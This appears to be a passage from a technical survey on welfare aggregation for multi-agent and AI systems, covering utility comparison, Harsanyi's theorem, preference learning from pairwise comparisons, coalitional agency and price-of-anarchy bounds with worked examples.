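Every scale rests on a judgement about the agents, so Hall and colleagues want engineers to state that judgement openly. Their design procedure has four steps: define each agent's utility, decide which comparisons are justified, set any weights and benchmarks, and report those choices along with the optimised result.

The right choice among the three rules for cutting back solar power depends on what the grid operator knows. If the homes have identical panels and tariffs, minimising the total cut is justified because a lost unit of electricity costs every home the same. If the operator can tell only which homes are worse affected, it should minimise the largest loss. If the homes differ in ways it cannot observe, maximising the product of their gains over a complete cut-off is the better choice.

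The mathematics of the product explains why it tolerates ignorance. In a simplified irrigation example, Shilov and colleagues give farm i an amount of water xᵢ, each unit of which is worth an unknown qᵢ to the farm. The farm's share of the water rights, cᵢ, serves as its exponent in the product. Taking logarithms turns the product into

c₁ log q₁ + … + cₙ log qₙ + c₁ log x₁ + … + cₙ log xₙ.

The unknown values appear only in the first n terms, which do not depend on the allocation. Maximising the remaining terms gives each farm water in proportion to its rights, a rule many regions already follow.

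*A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (Matt, Shilov and Bolognani, 2026) also treats households' utilities as non-comparable, but rejects maximizing their product because this can make a household worse off when the options improve. Suppose either of two homes could export all its power if the other exported none, and the product is highest when each exports 75%. A grid upgrade then lets home 2 export a fraction 1 − 0.3s of its power when home 1 exports a fraction s. The product is now highest when home 1 exports 100% and home 2 exports 70%. Home 2 therefore exports less than before the upgrade, although both homes could have exported about 77%.

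Matt and colleagues prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which would choose the 77%. It maximises the smallest value of

(uᵢ − dᵢ) / (mᵢ − dᵢ),

where dᵢ is what household i can fall back on and mᵢ is the most it could get if it did not have to share the grid. All households then move the same fraction of the way from fallback to best case. This is scaling from 0 to 1 combined with the minimum, and it relies on two reference points for each agent instead of one.

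Matt and colleagues show that several existing rules for cutting back solar power are versions of this one with a different reference point, or fallback. Suppose two homes can each generate 10 kW, and their shared line can carry 6 kW of exports. One home uses 2 kW and the other uses 6 kW. If the fallback is no generation, each may generate 7 kW, so they export 5 kW and 1 kW. If the fallback is each home's own consumption, each exports half its surplus, which is 4 kW and 2 kW. Choosing between these rules requires deciding what a household is entitled to before sharing begins.

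### Counting copied agents

Software agents are easy to copy, which can inflate the list of agents that a welfare function counts. Suppose the owner of car 2 runs three identical copies of its driving agent, each with car 2's payoffs. If every copy counts as an agent, the total is 12 with only car 1 on A, 20 with only car 2 there and 12 if they share it. The highest total now gives car 2 the fast road, although no units have changed. Averaging divides all three totals by 4, so the ranking stays the same. Rescaling does not affect how the product ranks the outcomes, but copying does, and the products are now 48, 432 and 81. Copying does not change the minimum.

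One remedy is to weight each agent by the number of individuals, or principals, it represents. Hall and colleagues allow this through the weights in a sum or the exponents in a product. In the car example, giving each copy a weight or exponent of 1/3 restores the original rankings. By the same reasoning, an agent that drives 40 bus passengers could count for more than one that drives a single commuter. This approach requires knowing whom each agent represents. It also treats copies purely as representatives, so it leaves out any interests they might have of their own.

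Because copying changes the number of agents, it also matters whether a designer maximises total or average utility. Ten agents with a utility of 6 each have a higher average than a hundred agents with a utility of 1 each, but a lower total (60 against 100). A designer who maximises the total has reason to keep adding copies as long as each one's utility exceeds the utility the others lose because of it, while one who maximises the average has reason to remove any agent below the average. For example, removing the car on B raises the average from 4 to 6 without making the other car better off.

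The total also needs a meaningful zero point. Subtracting 2 from everyone's utility preserves every agent's preferences, but the ten agents now have a total of 40 and the hundred a total of −100, which reverses their ranking by total. The averages fall to 4 and −1 and keep their order.

### What pairwise choices reveal

Designers often cannot observe utilities at all. To train a language model, developers commonly show people two responses, ask which is better, and fit a reward model that predicts the answers. These choices contain little information about strength of preference. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose response X over response Y. If every preference is worth one unit, X has the higher total utility by 20. If the 40 who prefer Y care three times as much, the data are the same, but Y has the higher total by 60. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social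 Choice Perspectives* that comparisons therefore cannot generally identify even the response with the highest total without further assumptions about people's preferences.

The standard training method still has to combine conflicting answers. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, it ranks responses to a prompt exactly as a Borda count would. As in a Borda count, each response's score depends on the other options, so adding near-copies of one response can change the scores of the rest.

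*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) adds structure by representing each response as a list of numbers and each person as a direction θ of length 1. A person's utility for a response is the inner product of the two. Comparing two responses reveals only which one has the higher utility for that person. If the differences between responses (first minus second) point in random directions, then averaging them, with zero in place of each difference where the person prefers the second response, gives a result proportional to θ. Pooling one answer each from many people therefore recovers the average θ, which is enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

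Knowing how people split on each question is not enough to find the response that an egalitarian would choose. Suppose half the people have preferences close to θ and the other half have the opposite preferences, close to −θ. Every question then splits them evenly, whatever θ is. All responses have an average utility of zero, but those in the direction of θ please one half at the expense of the other, while those at right angles to θ leave everyone near zero. An egalitarian would choose a response at right angles to θ, but cannot tell from the answers which responses those are.

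Ge and colleagues prove that, in their model, two comparisons per person solve this problem. The two answers show which preferences occur together in the same person, which is enough to identify the entire distribution of preferences. A single comparison can also be enough if people say whether their preference is strong. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reviews work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who similarly recommend three-way choices or other richer feedback when groups differ systematically.

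The extra question does not remove the need for interpersonal comparison. Giving every θ a length of 1 assumes that people's preferences are equally strong overall. If half the population cared ten times as much as the other half, people's answers to ordinary comparisons would not change, but the response with the highest total utility could.

People cannot express some egalitarian preferences through comparisons about single decisions, however many they answer. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proves this with two goods and two recipients. An egalitarian wants each recipient to get one good, but this preference doesn't determine who should get either good when each is considered separately. People can express it only by comparing ways of allocating both goods.

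## Can a group's choices be described by one utility function?

An agent whose preferences meet the conditions for expected utility acts as if it were maximising one utility function. If a group met the same conditions, an outsider could treat it as a single agent. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem describes what such a group must maximise but, as the previous section noted, does not specify the weights. Critics have challenged most of its seemingly mild assumptions.

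### Harsanyi's theorem

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state the theorem with three assumptions:

- Each member's ranking of lotteries over outcomes meets the conditions for expected utility.
- The group's ranking of the same lotteries meets them too.
- Ex ante Pareto: if one lottery is at least as good as another for every member, the group ranks it at least as high. If it is also better for some member, the group ranks it strictly higher. ("Ex ante" means before anyone knows the result of the lottery.)

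It follows that the group ranks lotteries by the expected value of

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where every weight wᵢ is positive. Harsanyi's original version assumed only that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, which allows zero or negative weights.

For two members, the proof is short. Write V(x, y) for the group's utility when member 1 gets x and member 2 gets y. Let 0 stand for each member's worst result, and set V(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, the coin decides between (x, y) and (0, 0), so the members win or lose together. In the second, it decides between (x, 0) and (0, y), so exactly one of them wins. Each member has an even chance of its prize in both cases and is indifferent between them. By the Pareto assumption, so is the group:

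½V(x, y) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(x, 0) + ½V(0, y).

Therefore V(x, y) = V(x, 0) + V(0, y). When member 2 gets its worst result, the group must rank lotteries as member 1 does, so V(x, 0) is a positive multiple of member 1's utility, measured from its worst result. By the same argument, V(0, y) is a positive multiple of member 2's utility, so V is a weighted sum of the two utilities.

This proof assumes that any result for one member can occur alongside any result for the other. The two cars don't fit that assumption, because they can't both have route A to themselves, but the theorem still holds for them. Suppose they toss a coin for A with probability ¾ and both take B with probability ¼. Each car expects ¾ × 4 = 3, which is what it gets from sharing A, so the group must be indifferent between this lottery and sharing A. If the group assigns utilities of s and t to the two splits, and 0 to both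 cars taking B, then sharing A must be worth ⅜(s + t). A weighted sum gives the same answer, because weights that make 6w₁ + 2w₂ = s and 2w₁ + 6w₂ = t also make 3w₁ + 3w₂ = ⅜(s + t).

### What the sum measures

Harsanyi saw the theorem as support for utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen objected that the theorem's utilities represent choices between gambles, and nothing in the theorem ties them to well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with a well-being of 5 each then have a total utility of 4.47, while a pair with 10 and 0 has 3.16. A group that maximises total utility would choose the equal distribution, although total well-being is the same in both.

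The weights have the same problem, because each one depends on the unit chosen for that member's utility. A weight of 2 does not have to mean that the group cares twice as much about that member. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) traces the dispute to a question of measurement. He and Sen had argued that expected utility theory provides only a ranking, while utilitarianism needs meaningful amounts of utility.

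Harsanyi replied that refusing to call these utilities welfare, while still using them to choose policies, would be a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves defends him better in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to any one numerical scale. People could say that one life went better than another, but the meaning of "twice as large a gain" was partly unsettled. Preferences over gambles are a reasonable way to settle it, so Harsanyi did not confuse utility with another, already well-defined quantity. Greaves accepts, however, that the theorem leads only to a weighted sum. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add an assumption of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This assumption requires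 comparing levels across people.

Even if Sen is right, the theorem connects attitudes to risk and to inequality, which people usually treat as separate. Suppose a guaranteed moderate level of well-being is better for each person than a double-or-nothing gamble on it. With a common utility scale, the group must then prefer an equal distribution of well-being to an unequal one with the same total. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that impartiality awkwardly requires the same attitude to risk in well-being to be correct for everyone.

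### Judging before or after the lottery

The economist Peter Diamond challenged a different assumption in 1967. Suppose the group in the two-car example must choose between always giving car 1 the fast road and tossing a coin for it. With equal weights, the expected total is 8 either way, so the group is indifferent. But the coin gives each car an expected 4, while the fixed assignment gives car 1 6 and car 2 only 2. Many people would say the coin is fairer and therefore better. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, give the example of one donated kidney and two patients with equal claims to it.

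The group's indifference comes from the independence condition of expected utility: mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two lotteries cannot change which is better. If the group is indifferent between the two ways of splitting the roads, it must also be indifferent to any lottery between them. To favour the coin, it needs a formula other than the weighted sum, and it then matters whether the group applies that formula to expected utilities or to final outcomes:

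| | Sum (either way) | Product of expected utilities | Minimum of expected utilities | Expected value of the final minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 always on A | 8 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Coin toss for A | 8 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Both cars on A | 6 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

The product and the minimum both rank the coin first when applied to expected utilities. When applied to final outcomes, the minimum scores the coin at only 2, because one car ends up with 2 however it lands. It then ranks sharing A above the coin, although both cars prefer the coin. The minimum therefore violates independence when applied to expected utilities and the Pareto assumption when applied to final outcomes. By Harsanyi's theorem, every formula except a weighted sum has one of these two faults, unless there are too few outcomes for the fault to show.

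Which fault is worse depends partly on how often the group decides. If the cars toss a coin every morning, each averages about 4 over a year, so equal chances lead to nearly equal results. If they toss only once and keep the result permanently, the loser gets 2 every morning, even though the toss was fair.

Harsanyi gave two replies in 1975, and Epstein and Segal try to answer them in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992). One reply is that a group that values the toss should want to toss again after seeing each result, so it would never decide. Epstein and Segal respond that the group should still take the first toss into account. Suppose it judges whole plans by the product of the cars' expected utilities. A single toss scores 4 × 4 = 16. A plan to toss again only if car 1 wins gives expected utilities of 3 for car 1 and 5 for car 2, so it scores 15. The group so has reason to keep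 the first result, but only if it still counts the chance that car 2 had and lost.

Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Nobody thinks reshuffling people's genes at random would be an improvement. Epstein and Segal agree, since nature has already held that lottery and another may add nothing. However, their theory doesn't specify from what point to count past luck, so it can't settle which luck a group should take into account.

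They also prove a counterpart to Harsanyi's theorem that replaces independence with two other conditions. When the group is indifferent between two options, a 30–70 lottery between them must be as good as a 70–30 one, and an even toss must be strictly better than either option if some members prefer one and some the other. Together with continuity and the Pareto assumption, these conditions require the group's utility to be a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities. For two agents with positive utilities, the product is one example. Apart from the mathematics, a group may also have reason to toss a coin because a lottery limits favouritism. A judge made this point about a crowded longboat in 1841, from which some passengers had been forced out without drawing lots.

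Defenders of the weighted sum can instead count the unfairness as part of the outcomes. If car 2's passenger gets 2 on route B after losing a fair toss, but only 1 after being sent there without one, the total is 8 with the coin and 7 without it. The sum then favours the coin without violating independence. This works only if the passengers mind being sent without a toss. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in the reply but say it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes. They prefer a theory in which people can value chances for their own sake, so that a 50% chance of getting a kidney can be worth more than half as much as getting it for certain.

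### When members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities, which Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler call "rather restrictive". Suppose car 1 gets A tomorrow if it rains, and car 2 gets A if it stays dry. Car 1 thinks the chance of rain is 80%, and car 2 thinks it is 20%. Each car expects 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2, more than the 4 it would expect from a coin toss. Yet whether or not it rains, one car will get 6 and the other 2, just as with the coin toss.

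Now suppose that arranging the bet lowers each car's utility by 1. Each still expects 4.2, so both prefer the bet to a coin toss without that loss, though only because they disagree about the chance of rain. The Pareto assumption then requires the group to prefer the bet as well. But their total utility is now certain to be 6 instead of 8, so a group that weighted the cars equally would reject the bet whatever single probability of rain it used.

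Choosing other weights does not solve the general problem. To respect both cars' preferences in every such choice, the group would have to weight each car's utility in each kind of weather by the probability that car gives to that weather. With equal starting weights, car 1 would count four times as much as car 2 if it rains (0.8 against 0.2) and a quarter as much if it stays dry, but a single utility function would need the same ratio in both cases.

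Two impossibility results make this precise. In 1979, Hylland and Zeckhauser studied groups that derive their probabilities only from their members' probabilities, and their utilities only from their members' utilities. They proved that, under mild further conditions, such a group must adopt one member's probabilities to satisfy the Pareto assumption in every case. Mongin showed in 1995 that combining beliefs and utilities together does not avoid the problem. If the members differ enough in both, a group that maximises expected utility and is indifferent whenever all its members are must take its beliefs and utilities from a single member. Even that does not satisfy the stronger Pareto assumption used above.

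The Pareto assumption is the most doubtful part of this argument. Greaves reports an objection by Mongin and d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes, but their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. A group could apply the Pareto assumption only where its members agree on the probabilities. It would then still apply to the coin toss but not to the bet on rain. However, the group would sometimes have to overrule a choice that every member wants.

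### When members discount the future differently

An agent's discount factor is the number by which it multiplies utility for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, utility ten steps away counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% of its present value. With a factor of 0.5, it counts for about 0.1%. If both agents start with equal weight in the group's sum, the patient agent's utility counts about 357 times as much as the impatient agent's after ten steps, because (0.9/0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 357. The weights therefore change with the date, as they changed with the weather in the bet.

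Suppose the two cars have these discount factors and the group plans who gets route A each morning. With equal weights, it doesn't matter who gets A on the first morning, but the patient car should have it every morning after that. If the impatient car starts with ten times the weight, it should have A for the first four mornings, and the patient car should have it from then on. But if the group makes a new plan each morning with those same starting weights, the impatient car gets A every morning. A single agent with a constant discount factor never has this conflict between its plan and its later choices. To avoid it, the group has to keep discounting from the date of the original plan.

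The conflict remains even when the agents receive identical rewards. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, describe a hotel that earns each of its two owners $3 million a year. Expanding it costs each owner $1 million and replaces that year's income. From then on, each earns $6 million a year. Alice has a discount factor of ⅔ and would expand at once. Bob has a factor of ⅓ and would never expand. Their combined discounted income depends on how long they wait:

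| When they expand | Alice ($ million) | Bob ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| After one year | 10.3 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| After two years | 9.9 | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| After three years | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| Never | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Waiting two years gives the highest total, although neither owner would choose it alone. A rule based only on the hotel's present state can't produce this plan, because the hotel is in the same state every year before the expansion. Expanding with probability ¼ each year gives an expected total of about 13.67, more than either fixed rule but less than the two-year wait.

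Bahmani and colleagues prove that an optimal strategy needs only the current state and a count of the steps so far, with no random choices. After enough steps, it follows whatever plan is best for the most patient agent and uses the others' preferences only to break ties. A computer can find such a strategy efficiently if the agents' discount factors are not too close together. When the factors are close, the count can get long. In one example, with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, the upper bound on the count is 762 steps. Finding the best rule without a counter is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

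Giving the impatient agent a higher starting weight can delay the point at which the patient agent's preferences dominate, but can't prevent it. That makes the plain discounted sum a questionable measure for a long-lived system, since it eventually gives almost no weight to an impatient agent that is still part of the system.

### Coalitions instead of one maximiser

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that a single utility function is too inflexible a model of a group. Suppose two agents are dividing cakes, and each one's utility is the number of cakes it gets. A group that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities gives every cake to the agent with the larger weight. If the weights are equal, the group is indifferent between all divisions, so a tiny incentive could lead it to give everything to one agent. The agents might want the group to respect both their interests, but a weighted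 sum cannot represent that preference. They could toss a coin, but a group that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, and the loser would have a reason to back out. Each agent also has a reason to misreport its utility when the group sets the weights.

Ngo proposes that the agents agree on a procedure for making decisions. In the simplest example, one agent cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. Other groups might vote, or give each member authority over one kind of decision. With a good procedure, each member does best by following it honestly, and the group can handle decisions that nobody foresaw. Ngo calls this coalitional agency and applies it at every scale, from countries down to the competing goals inside one mind. In a fuller version, the parts of an agent settle their predictions through a prediction market, choose actions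 by auction and vote on values.

In an earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo treats an AI's goals as subagents that bargain to protect their own interests. He acknowledges that this is speculative. Subagents would need some awareness of their situation, and it is unclear what would make their agreements binding. A more capable version of an AI might face strong pressure to break promises made by an earlier version that understood much less.

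Some readers replied that the cake example proves less than it seems to. An agent whose utility is proportional to the amount of cake it gets has no objection to all-or-nothing deals. If each agent is equally likely to turn out to be the cheaper one to supply, both can gain by agreeing in advance to give that agent all the cake. If the agents value additional cake less and less, maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities already divides the cake. With square-root utilities and equal weights, an even split of one cake scores 1.41, and giving it all to one agent scores 1.

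Another reader argued that agents merging into one should want a Pareto-optimal result, since otherwise both could do better, and that they can get one by maximising some weighted sum of their utilities. At most, the reader said, they might need a coin toss to choose which weighted sum to maximise. The two cars are in this position, because their two splits and every lottery between them have the same total. A forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, defends the weighted sum by arguing that intuitions about sharing out good things fairly are a poor guide to sharing out utility.

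Ngo accepted the points about the cake but replied that the deals fail under realistic conditions. Each agent would exaggerate how much it loses by supplying the other. An agent that learned it would get no more cake would want to leave. An outside ally of one agent could also offer the group cheaper food on condition that this agent eats it. These are good reasons to distrust a weighted sum as a rule for governing agents that can lie or leave, but weaker reasons to reject it as a standard for judging outcomes. Harsanyi's theorem concerns how to rank lotteries when the utilities are known. It doesn't address how to get members to report their utilities or keep their promises. Coalitional agency does not yet have a precise mathematical formulation.

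### When pooling benefits every member

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) prove theorems about a narrower question, whether several agents can merge into one so that all of them benefit. They represent an agent as a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes the agent favours more. The agent's utility for outcome o is log Pᵢ(o). They use the logarithm because most neural networks learn by maximising the log of the probability they give to their training data.

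They compare two ways of combining such agents, using weights βᵢ that add up to 1. Linear pooling averages the probabilities. It is equivalent to picking one member at random and letting it decide. Logarithmic pooling multiplies them:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted sum of the members' utilities, minus a constant, so logarithmic pooling has the same additive form as Harsanyi's theorem. An outcome that any one member considers very unlikely gets a low probability in the pool.

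A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the pool's distribution than under its own. With two outcomes, two agents with different distributions can't both benefit. An agent that gives the first outcome a probability above ½ gains only if the pool raises that probability, and one that gives it less than ½ gains only if the pool lowers it. The pool's probability lies between the two agents' probabilities, so at least one of them loses.

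With three outcomes, both agents can gain from logarithmic pooling. Suppose agent 1 has probabilities of 0.3, 0.001 and 0.699, and agent 2 has 0.001, 0.3 and 0.699. Both favour the third outcome, but each strongly disfavours the other's second choice. With equal weights, the pool gives about 0.024 to each of the first two outcomes and 0.953 to the third. Each agent's expected utility rises from −0.618 to −0.533. Linear pooling would give 0.15, 0.15 and 0.699, and each agent's expected utility would fall to about −1.47.

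Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make some members better off without making others worse off, however many outcomes there are. This is because averaging makes the pool at least as spread out as its members are on average, while a member gains from joining only if the pool is less spread out than that member.

Logarithmic pooling can also fail. Some sets of agents are incompatible, meaning that at least one member is worse off no matter which positive weights the pool uses. If a group benefits all its members, it still does after small changes to the pool, provided the members adjust with it. Copying a member also does no harm if the copies split its weight, which is the remedy described in the previous section.

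A member made up of smaller agents can gain from joining a group while one of those agents loses. For example, a firm could gain from a merger that leaves one of its departments worse off. An observer who checks only the top-level members could therefore call an arrangement good for everyone when some of the agents inside those members are losing.

These results also depend on a lenient definition of benefit. In the example, each agent alone gets its favourite outcome only 70% of the time, because it samples from its own distribution. If it chose its favourite every time, its utility would be −0.358, which is better than the pool offers. An agent that fully controlled the outcome and maximised its own utility could not gain by joining a pool. The two cars lack that control because each car's outcome depends on the other.

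## How much utility is lost when each agent acts for itself?

The two cars get a total of 6 when each chooses for itself, although they could get 8. The price of anarchy measures this loss as the best achievable system-level utility divided by the system-level utility of the worst equilibrium. For the cars, it is 8/6, or 4/3. When agents have costs instead of utilities, such as minutes of delay, it is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. A value of 1 means the agents lose nothing by acting separately.

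The price of stability makes the same comparison with the best equilibrium. The cars have only one equilibrium, so their price of stability is also 4/3. The two measures differ in an example from Amar's *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* (2026), where two travellers each pick a route and pay these costs:

| | Traveller 2 takes route 1 | Traveller 2 takes route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Traveller 1 takes route 1** | 8, 8 | 4, 5 |
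| **Traveller 1 takes route 2** | 5, 4 | 7, 7 |

Taking different routes is an equilibrium and has the lowest total cost, 9, so the price of stability is 1. In another equilibrium, each traveller tosses a coin. Both routes then have an expected cost of 6, so neither traveller can gain by choosing differently. The expected total is 12, so the price of anarchy is 12/9, or 4/3 again. The price of stability is more relevant if someone, such as the maker of a navigation app, can recommend an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy if the agents have to find one themselves.

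### Pigou's roads and Braess's paradox

The economist Arthur Pigou was probably the first to point out this kind of loss, in 1920, according to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017). In his example, two roads connect the same places. The wide road always takes an hour, and the narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so at equilibrium everyone uses it and the trip takes an hour. If half the drivers moved to the wide road, their trip would still take an hour, but the other half's would take 30 minutes. The average would fall from 60 minutes to 45, so the price of anarchy is 60/45 = 4/3.

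This change would leave nobody worse off, whereas one of the two cars has to give up 1 when they split. The new arrangement still isn't an equilibrium, because a driver on the wide road could save half an hour by moving back, and other drivers would bear nearly all of the extra delay.

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that building a road can make everyone slower. *Braess's paradox in tandem-running ants* (2026) gives a version with 40 drivers and two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes as many minutes as there are drivers on it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. One route starts with the narrow road and the other starts with the wide road. The drivers split evenly, so each takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

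Now suppose a new link, which takes no time to cross, lets drivers use both narrow roads. A narrow road takes 40 minutes even with everyone on it, so each driver saves time by choosing it over a wide one. All 40 drivers use both narrow roads, and each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route alone would take 85.

The link would help slightly if only a few drivers took it. The average trip is shortest, at 64.7 minutes, when four drivers use the link and the other 36 don't. Those four trips take 44 minutes each, and the rest take 67. The price of anarchy with the link is 80/64.7, or about 1.24.

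*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) cites reports of the paradox from New York, Boston and Seoul, and *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (2026) cites a proof by Valiant and Roughgarden that it is likely in a natural model of random networks. Researchers also use the paradox to test AI agents. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025), 18 language-model agents choose routes in a network where it can occur. If they all take the added bridge, each agent's route cost is 360, compared with 300 at the equilibrium without the bridge.

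### Limits on the loss

Pigou's two roads are the worst case for a large class of networks. Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that if delays rise in a straight line with traffic, and each driver is a negligible part of that traffic, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3, however many roads the network has. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga point out in *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) that two parallel roads are enough to reach this limit.

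The proof is short. Let x be the traffic on a road at equilibrium and y its traffic in the best plan, and let the road's delay be ax + b. At equilibrium, no driver would save time by switching to the route that the best plan assigns them. The total travel time at equilibrium is therefore no greater than the sum of y(ax + b) over all roads. Because (y − x/2)² cannot be negative, xy is at most y² + x²/4, and so

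y(ax + b) ≤ y(ay + b) + ¼x(ax + b).

Adding this up over all roads shows that the equilibrium total is at most the best total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total. Three quarters of the equilibrium total is therefore at most the best total, so the equilibrium total is at most 4/3 of the best total.

The same argument works for other games. Let C(s) be the total cost when the agents choose s, and let t be any alternative set of choices. Suppose each agent considers switching to its part of t while the others stay at s. The game is smooth, with constants λ and μ, if for every s and t

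c₁(t₁, s₋₁) + … + cₙ(tₙ, s₋ₙ) ≤ λC(t) + μC(s),

where cᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) is agent i's cost when it alone switches. If s is an equilibrium, no agent gains by switching, so the left side is at least C(s). Hence C(s) ≤ λC(t) + μC(s), and the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ), provided μ is below 1. *On the Robustness of the Approximate Price of Anarchy* (2014) calls this a three-line proof and notes that it needs a system-level cost no greater than the sum of the agents' costs.

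When delay rises in a straight line with traffic and each driver adds a negligible amount of traffic, λ = 1 and μ = ¼. When each agent adds noticeably to the traffic, as the two cars do, the constants become 5/3 and 1/3, and the limit rises to 2.5. *Learning in Games* (2016) lists these values and gives limits for auctions of 1.58 when winners pay their own bids and 2 when all bidders pay.

In games where agents maximize utility, the inequality is reversed and the limit becomes (1 + μ)/λ. The best constants for the two cars are λ = ¾ and μ = ⅜, which give a limit of 11/6, or about 1.83. This is well above the actual ratio of 1.33 because the inequality must hold for every outcome, including those that are not equilibria.

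This strictness is also what makes the method useful, since real agents may never settle into an equilibrium. Suppose agents play repeatedly and learn well enough that, looking back, none would have done much better on average by making the same choice every time. Their play then approaches what game theorists call a coarse correlated equilibrium. The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explain that every limit proved by smoothness holds there too. Over a finite number of rounds T, the average cost is at most

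[λ/(1 − μ)] × (lowest cost) + (total regret)/[T(1 − μ)],

where an agent's regret is the most it could have saved over all T rounds with one fixed choice. Amar verified this version in the proof checker Lean.

The guarantee applies only to the costs that the agents try to reduce. If an app adds charges, drivers can learn to minimise their bills without minimising their travel times. In Amar's example with the two travellers, penalties for changing routes keep both on route 1, at a total cost of 16 instead of 9.

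### When there is no limit

The limit is higher when delays rise more steeply with traffic. If Pigou's narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours instead of x, everyone still uses it at equilibrium and takes an hour. The best plan moves about a fifth of the drivers to the wide road, which cuts the average to 17 minutes, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5. With x¹⁰⁰, the price of anarchy is about 18, and it keeps growing with the exponent.

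The size of the loss also depends on the welfare function. The 4/3 limit applies to total travel time. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) reports that the loss can be arbitrarily large, even with straight-line delays, if a network is judged by its slowest traveller.

The structure of the network can also determine whether a limit exists. Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, discuss games in which people choose what opinion to express, weighing agreement with their neighbours against their own beliefs. On a fixed network where influence runs both ways, the price of anarchy is at most 9/8. If influence can run in only one direction, there is no limit. (In their own simulations, populations of language models had about five times the ratio of rule-following agents, though this compares observed play with the best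 opinions on the same network, not with an equilibrium.)

In other games, the loss grows with the number of agents. *The price of anarchy in the max-distance network creation game* (Schlegel, 2026) studies agents that build a network together. Each agent pays for the links it buys and for its distance to the farthest agent. When a link costs the same as one step of distance, some equilibria have a price of anarchy that grows roughly like 2 to the power √(log₂ n) for n agents. This growth is slower than any positive power of n, but it has no upper limit.

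The price of anarchy can be arbitrarily high even with four agents. In one of Amar's games, four travellers reach an equilibrium in which one has a cost of 3 and the others have none, although another arrangement would give everyone zero cost. Reaching that arrangement would require at least one traveller who already has no cost to change route, and that traveller has no reason to. If every route also has a small fixed cost ε, the price of anarchy is (3 + 4ε)/(4ε), which is 76 when ε = 0.01. The equilibrium's total cost is always 3 more than the best arrangement's, so the ratio is high only because the best arrangement's cost is close to zero.

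These are worst cases, and typical losses can be much smaller. *When is selfish routing bad?* cites an estimated upper limit of 1.11 to 1.22 on the price of anarchy for Singapore's road traffic. Amar computed every fixed-choice equilibrium of 92 small route-choice games. In the 88 games where the lowest possible cost was above zero, the highest ratio of equilibrium cost to lowest cost was 5. In the 44 games based on examples from an earlier thesis, the highest ratio was 1.05.

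### Changing the units changes the ratio

A price of anarchy based on the sum of utilities depends on the scales of the agents' utilities, because the sum does. Multiplying car 2's payoffs by 10 makes the best total 62 and the equilibrium total 33, so the ratio rises from 1.33 to 1.88. Larger multipliers bring it closer to 2. Adding 10 to car 2's payoffs instead lowers the ratio to 18/16, or 1.13, and adding a large enough constant brings it arbitrarily close to 1.

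Smoothness has the same weakness, because rescaling one agent's payoffs changes the constants λ and μ. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* therefore replaces the sum with Nash welfare, which multiplies the agents' gains over a baseline outcome in which each gets nothing. Each gain is raised to an exponent, and the exponents add up to 1, so for two equally important agents Nash welfare is the square root of the product of their gains. If the baseline is both cars on B, the ratio for the cars is √12/√9, or about 1.15, whatever the scale of either car's payoffs. Without the square roots, the ratio is 12/9, or about 1.33. Both ratios describe the same loss, but a result reported in one form can't be compared directly with a result reported in the other.

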